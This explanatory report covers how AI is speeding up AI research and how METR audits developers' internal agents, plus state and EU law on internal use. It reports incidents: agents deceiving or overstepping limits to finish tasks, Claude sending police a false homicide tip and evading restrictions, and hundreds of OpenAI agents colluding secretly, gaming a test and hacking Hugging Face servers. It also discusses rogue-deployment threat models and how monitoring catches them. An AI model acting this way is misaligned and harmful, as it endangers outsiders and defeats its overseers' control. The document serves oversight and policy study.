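Claude already helps with work other than writing code, such as finding the cause of the crashing training jobs. If it also made the other half of the project twice as fast, the project would take 3.125 days instead of ten, and research would go 3.2 times as fast. Researchers may also change their methods when code takes less time to write, testing ten versions of an idea where they would once have thought hard and tested one. Economists often describe such substitution with a Cobb–Douglas function, in which output is the product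 of the inputs, each raised to a power. If coding and other work each have a power of one half, making coding eight times as productive multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before. This figure measures the amount of code, not how fast the same work gets done. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that if every project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and nobody wrote useless code, a company could at most double its code by speeding up coding alone. An eightfold rise means that at least one of these conditions is false. Kwa concluded that AI had plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

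The extra code may also be less useful. AI may use more lines for the same function, or engineers may build convenient tools that nobody would have paid a person to write. One commenter on Kwa's note described using AI to test more product ideas without finding good ones more often. If AI makes equally useful coding only three times as fast, the original formula gives a speed-up of 1.5.

AI seems to speed up judgement less than any other part of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to choosing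 a research direction, where months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. METR's estimate for Anthropic is based on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely progress on them reflects broader ability.

### What doubling the pace would require

The formula gives the speed-up of researchers' work, which is only one input to better models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

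Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling a year, for two in total. Doubling that pace means four a year. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, again using a Cobb–Douglas function. If the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Later discoveries are also harder than earlier ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.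 Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that after several months at that pace the required factor would be roughly ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed outside Anthropic.

If AI sped up only the coding half of the work, labour could at most double. Algorithms would then improve √2, or 1.41, times as fast, and overall progress would rise from 2 doublings a year to 2.41, an increase of about 20%. Under these assumptions, METR's estimate of a twofold speedup would require AI to do much more for researchers than write code. Even the lower figure of 1.4 would require about three times as much labour. Alternatively, experiments may matter less than Cotra assumes, or the index may exaggerate recent progress.

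Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is consistent with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own gain at about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence, because someone who finishes a coding task in an hour instead of a day may report a large gain even if the week's research advances only slightly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised an earlier company survey because Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent answering it. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a jump from 1.6 to 10 within months would need better evidence than staff impressions.

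### When the loop sustains itself

Doubling the pace of research once is different from starting a process that keeps accelerating. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software further. The *return* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The loop keeps accelerating on its own only if the return is above 1.

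The table shows how long each doubling of total research would take if the first took 12 months.

| Return | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

With a return of 0.5, each improvement helps, but the AI researchers get better at finding new ideas more slowly than those ideas get harder to find. With a return of 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, until the process reaches a physical limit.

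The need to run experiments makes the condition stricter. If labour and computing power matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies research output by only √2, which is half a doubling, so the return would have to exceed 2. But better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If experiments gain as much as labour does, the return again only has to exceed 1. Some experiments have to be large, though, and training a new model takes weeks or months however quickly AI can propose improvements to it.

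The calculation also leaves out people, who still do essential work at Anthropic. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the formula for coding would limit the total speedup to a factor of ten. Cotra argues that if AI keeps taking over more of the work, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. That extrapolation requires the human share to keep shrinking and the return to stay high.

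According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for judging whether the loop could sustain itself, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders cannot use the published version to estimate the return.

Research could also keep speeding up for some time with a return below 1, because Anthropic's supply of chips isn't fixed. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. This second loop runs through customers and investors, so outsiders can follow it more easily than the one inside the company.

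### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses the dangers posed by its own models. The first, published in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

METR reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, persuaded it. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could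 greatly speed up research well before replacing researchers. Nine months later, METR estimated that this was happening.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case depended substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through earlier work with the company, but a reader of the February report could not have repeated METR's check.

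Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, covered models as of 15 July and ran to 186 pages. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report that its staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observed that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had become saturated. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing a lot that it did not have to.

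*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions, which differed on the most important number, how much AI had sped up research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

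Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to a threshold in the company's own safety policy. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

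### Anthropic's own threshold

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety policy. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

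In its share-offering filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had done so. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

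Because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, Anthropic could reach this conclusion without accepting METR's measurement. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether it agrees that current models already cause most of the speed-up, or whether the August report understated the situation. Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, and a policy meant to give early warning ought to allow it. But forecasts about unreleased models are among the claims outsiders are least able to test.

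Anthropic's move to the stock market helped here. US securities law can make a company liable for misleading statements in a share-offering filing, which gives such a statement more weight than a blog post. Shareholders also now have a reason to ask what the company does about the threshold. On 12 September, while METR was still working inside the company, Amodei had already called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

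### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text without METR's consent. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its competitors develop AI faster.

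METR said it had seen evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but without this evidence they can't repeat the reasoning that led METR to its main estimate or to the figure of 80%. They also can't find out which stages of training have sped up most, or how fast Anthropic expects to be moving in a year. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

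Anthropic's reason for the redaction is credible. A competitor that learned which part of training had improved most would know where to direct its own researchers, and could speed up the whole industry. But the same reason would justify redacting almost any good evidence of acceleration, and the company with the most to hide about its pace would have the strongest case. Evidence that explains why research has become faster also helps other companies speed up theirs.

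Even without publication, a second evaluator or a government office could check the full version in confidence. This would be worthwhile because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. A second team might well arrive at 1.5 or 2.5 from the same material.

### Acceleration on rented chips

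Anthropic reached this pace on computing power that it mostly rents. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration also suggests that owning clusters is unnecessary, because the main benefit of ownership is control over computing power. Google, which owns its clusters, reported no significant acceleration in October. The Anthropic and Google results are not directly comparable, since Google assessed itself and used different measures, but they do not support the idea that a developer must own its computing power for AI to speed up its research.

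Owning chips could still affect how long the acceleration lasts. If experiments matter as much as Cotra assumes, a developer whose researchers are waiting for chips gains little from better coding agents. A developer that owns its chips can immediately give more of them to its researchers, though it can then serve fewer customers. Anthropic can do the same with its leased capacity until the leases end.

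The landlords' records could not have replaced METR's work or the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped. METR's findings came from staff interviews and internal data, which Anthropic would have controlled just as much if it had owned every building.

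## METR's assessment of agents used inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small operations of their own without permission, but could not protect those operations against a serious effort to shut them down. SpaceX did not participate. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, and OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own tests.

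### Means, motive and opportunity

The study covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on which unpublished facts it could use, and wrote the public report.

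METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For example, an agent asked to repair a program might also start ten copies of itself on the company's cluster to work on something else, without anyone knowing or approving. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

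Means are the harmful actions that agents can carry out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided they could easily check their progress along the way. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions.

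To assess motive, METR asked whether agents might attempt harmful actions. It relied much more on actual incidents than on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. It collected cases from companies' published and private reports and from its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to conceal this. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. But a motive can be ordinary. An agent that runs short of computing power might take more than its share just to complete its assignment.

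Opportunity means whether an attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR found that monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and were not fully reliable. The best models still had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so monitoring that text was likely to work.

### Why a small deployment would probably not last

METR concluded that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from a company that was actively investigating, or keep one running once the company made shutting it down a high priority. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary on the study, explains that an agent would have to complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake. Agents made obvious errors in this kind of work, and investigators could compare the company's cloud logs, billing records and network data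 for inconsistencies.

Small risks of error add up quickly. As an invented example, suppose a deployment survives only if an agent gets 50 steps right in a row.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Real agents may recover from some mistakes, and companies may overlook others, but the table suggests why a rogue deployment that would probably fail today could succeed after a fairly small gain in reliability. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

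METR's conclusion also assumes that the company is already looking for a problem. It does not cover how long a company would take to notice one, which depends on its staff as much as on its agents.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

Outside testing usually covers one model shortly before its release. METR instead examined each company as a whole, and designed a process it could repeat at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing.

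It did so partly because opportunity depends on the company. Testing a model can show what it is able to do and, to some extent, how it tends to behave, but not what an employee's agent has permission to change, which of its actions the company monitors or who reads the alerts. The same model could be fairly safe at a company with tight permissions and dangerous at one with loose permissions. This used to matter less because, as 80,000 Hours points out, agents were too unreliable to do much harm even with a good opportunity.

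METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of individual models at release, which may come months after the company has started using them internally.

The approach suits integrated companies particularly well. A single agreement with Google could cover all the relevant records, whereas an assessor of Anthropic might also have to ask its compute providers. An integrated company may update its models too often for anyone to assess each version, but its permissions and monitoring rules probably change more slowly. Cursor, for example, released a new model version every few hours. Grok Build offers rivals' models, so an assessment of Grok alone could miss some of the agents that SpaceX's staff use.

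An assessment of a company also goes out of date. METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after the period it covers ended. In May and June, OpenAI began training several new research models, and one of them drove the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR had tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. On 5 December, the front page of METR's website listed its later work at OpenAI and Anthropic but no second Frontier Risk Report.

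### The terms of access

The companies took part voluntarily, and METR did not charge them. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

METR has to protect the secrets of four competitors. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved receive information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would be unlikely to cooperate without this rule, but it may also limit how many people at METR can check a colleague's interpretation of the evidence.

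The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required approval for some reports. Each company could still remove or anonymise any unpublished fact about itself. METR agreed to mention such changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR found no such gaps, though the companies did remove several details that supported the report's main claims. Anthropic later removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the company's research pace.

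METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That makes it hard for readers to tell which company had the weakest monitoring, one of the first things a regulator would want to know.

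### Companies that did not take part

SpaceX was not one of the four participants. It had absorbed xAI two weeks before the study period began, so it was already a frontier developer with its own clusters, though it did not yet own Cursor. METR's published list of companies with which it has piloted risk assessments includes the four participants and Amazon, but not SpaceX or xAI. METR does not say whether it invited either company.

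METR can do nothing when a company declines. A company could also leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its unpublished information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. METR offered this option to maintain its relationships with the companies, and the option may have helped persuade them to try an untested process. But it also removes most of the embarrassment of refusing. The public can't tell whether METR never approached SpaceX, SpaceX refused, or SpaceX started and withdrew.

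Voluntary participation probably also affects the results. A company that suspects its safeguards are poor has the most reason to decline an assessment. If the four participants were more confident in their safeguards than other developers, METR's findings would understate the risk across the industry. METR intends to repeat the exercise with any willing company, according to 80,000 Hours. With a legal right of access, companies could not decline.

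Owning clusters does not by itself keep a company from taking part in METR's assessment. Google and Meta own theirs and took part, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly rent. But with only four participants and no list of companies that refused, nobody can tell whether integrated companies are more likely to decline.

### Anthropic's false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July.

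Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model found a form for witnesses on a page about the killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

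The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not investigate it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company made it public eleven days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In the same disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

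The evidence was in Anthropic's logs the whole time, and the model was not hiding anything. The problem was largely caused by how Anthropic had set up the task, so testing Haiku 4.5 before its release would probably not have revealed it. A compute provider would not have noticed one web form among all of Anthropic's traffic either.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, also took part. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them began looking for ways to cheat.

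OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

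The table combines OpenAI's timeline with details from Axios and from Willison (2026), who described Hugging Face's own disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know about the message board |
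| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service | The security team rebuilt the service without realising that agents were cooperating |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible |
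| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

OpenAI's staff therefore saw the first signs at least seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. OpenAI wrote that it should have responded earlier. It already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for evaluations in which models of this capability use tools, and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

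The incident does not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI launched the agents for an approved purpose. But nobody had approved what the agents did next, and they were soon running code on another company's computers. Their behaviour partly matches METR's findings from the spring. They were trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting power, and OpenAI began stopping them on the day it started a broader investigation. But they resumed contact with each other as soon as OpenAI had rebuilt the service in early July, and they divided the work among hundreds of agents. This is some evidence for METR's forecast that unauthorised operations would become harder to stop. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

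Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios, so three of METR's four participants have now reported such cases. Anthropic wrote that each of its cases involved a single copy of Claude, which did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what it had done.

### Who is in a position to notice

OpenAI had already identified its own agents as the attackers when it brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August and received more than a thousand complete transcripts of agents' work. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact unpublished information and set the scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the agents' later break-in to its systems. METR could therefore explain what the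 agents did, but the explanation of why OpenAI missed the warnings comes from OpenAI.

An assessor who visited occasionally could not have caught either incident as it happened, but might have found out beforehand that a company was running tests on the live internet without its usual monitoring. An assessment of a whole company can find this kind of weakness, which a test of one model would miss.

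Hugging Face is the only outsider known to have detected either incident at the time, because it was the victim of the attack. It could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but only OpenAI's records could show whose agent it was. Between 13 and 19 July the agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and no outside company could have raised the alarm about that. OpenAI's account mentions no warning from the firms that rent computing power to it.

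These two cases give little reason to think that renting makes internal misconduct by agents easier to detect. Ownership could still matter, because agents at a company that owns its clusters, code editor and internal services have more places to cause damage before they reach anything that belongs to someone else. An attack on rented systems would harm the outside company that owns them, whereas the same attack at Google might affect only Google.

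### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's access depends on employees who answer its questions. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a program manager.

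OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear company policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published the specific violations.

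The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

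The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may describe the same conduct. An employee who tells an auditor more than a manager intended has helped the auditor and may also have broken a confidentiality rule. Outsiders can't judge whether Korbak broke one, because they haven't seen the messages or the rule. Neither account explains why OpenAI would dismiss someone over contact with METR only weeks after inviting METR back twice and giving it more data than it had at first.

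The researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Even if it does neither, and even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may become more careful about what they say, which could weaken an assessment without anyone refusing access or redacting anything. Without a written rule, an employee who is unsure whether a fact is confidential has good reason to leave it out. An access agreement could set out in writing what staff may tell an auditor and protect those who follow it.

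## What California, New York and EU law require on internal use

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the market, but it probably covers some internal use. Under both state laws, a developer that gives an unreleased model to an independent coding-tool firm must publish a report. If the developer buys the firm, it may be able to give the firm's engineers the model without publishing that report.

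### The three laws in December 2026

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

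A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

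New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text copies most of SB 53's definitions, creates an office to administer the law, and lets that office add reporting rules (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show their compliance. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a framework describing in general terms how they manage risk. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must submit a detailed Model Report only when they place a model on the market. The fines in the table are those in the Act as adopted in 2024.

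| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with group revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
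| Report on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | General framework |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | No fixed schedule for internal use |
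| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month in rent, so a $1 million fine would equal about 14 minutes of rent.

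### Which internal use counts

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points, and regulators' lack of independent information. On scope, both state laws require developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the model.

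New York's March amendment did not define internal use either, though the new office could do so by rule. California's Office of Emergency Services could not, because SB 53 lets it write rules only to accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions by 1 January 2027, but "deploy" and internal use are not among them.

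The duty to report also covers only a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. The developer's own framework largely determines when the developer makes an assessment, so a company that rarely assesses internal use has little to report.

Faster AI research is not a catastrophic risk under these definitions, so neither state law requires developers to report how much their agents speed up that research. The public learned of METR's estimate for Anthropic because Anthropic had invited METR in. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address.

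How far the AI Act applies to internal use depends on interpretation. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Recital 97 adds that if a company builds its own model into such a system, the model should be treated as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act therefore covers most internal use of these models in the EU. They also argue that its exemption for scientific research does not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development.

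However, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code of a commercial editor is fairly clearly essential to a product. A developer could more easily claim the exemption for a model that only runs experiments, the use that matters most for a self-improvement loop.

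### Before and after buying a coding-tool firm

Suppose a large developer gives an unreleased model to an independent firm that makes a coding tool, and the firm's engineers use the model to write the tool's software. Three months later the developer buys the firm, and the engineers keep using the model for the same work.

Before the purchase, both state laws fairly clearly require the developer to publish a transparency report by the time it hands the model to the independent firm. The handover counts as deployment because, under both laws, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a "third party", here the independent firm, use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played.

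Giving another company access to a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A firm that mainly tests the model or helps to train it can therefore receive it without the developer deploying it, even while the two companies are separate. The firm itself owes no report in either case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on others' models are not frontier developers.

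After the purchase, whether the developer is still deploying the model depends on whether a subsidiary counts as a third party, a term neither law defines. Both laws define "affiliate" to include any company the developer controls, but they use the word only when adding up revenue. Lawmakers could have excluded affiliates from "third party" but did not. California's law also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. These points support reading "third party" to include subsidiaries, in which case the developer is still deploying the model.

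The developer could reply that nobody ordinarily calls a company's own subsidiary a third party, and that the laws have separate rules for internal use. New York's text supports this argument more than California's does, because it defines a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", so a parent and its subsidiary could be one developer. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the agreement behind the governor's signature, which referred in another context to an "unaffiliated third party". The phrase suggests that some third parties are affiliated, but it is weak evidence because it comes from outside the statute.

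A court could accept either reading. If the developer dissolves the firm and employs its engineers directly, no third party remains and the use is clearly internal. SpaceX kept Cursor as a subsidiary, so it is uncertain whether the use counts as internal.

| Who uses the unreleased model | California and New York | EU, if the use takes place there |
|---|---|---|
| An independent firm's engineers, for their own work | Deployment; public report | Placed on the market; detailed report to the AI Office |
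| An independent firm that mainly tests or helps develop it | Not deployment | Probably outside the rules for models |
| The same engineers at a subsidiary, working on its product | Unclear | Probably covered |
| The same engineers, employed directly by the developer | Internal use; confidential summaries | Probably covered |
| The tool's customers, whoever owns the firm | Deployment; public report | Placed on the market; detailed report to the AI Office |

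The EU outcome changes less because the Act also covers a company's own use. It is less clear which documents the AI Office would receive. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer arguably must also submit a Model Report. Kwon and Casper still expect regulators to see mainly the general framework for systems used only inside a company.

In California and New York, the purchase could therefore replace a public report with confidential summaries, but only while the firm's staff can use a model that its customers can't. Once the tool offers the model to customers, the developer has to publish the report whether or not it owns the tool.

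Being acquired can also add to a firm's duties. A firm that has trained its own frontier model and has revenue of $300 million must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report for each model it deploys. If a group with billions in revenue buys the firm, the firm counts as a large developer and must also publish a framework and report on internal use.

New York will also require each large developer to file a statement naming itself, its trading names, its offices and its main owners. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the developer must renew the statement when a model changes owners or the details change materially. In the example, the developer owns the model throughout, so the purchase would require a new statement only if it changed something else in it, such as a trading name. The statement would not describe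 what the firm's engineers do with the model.

### An agent retrained every three days

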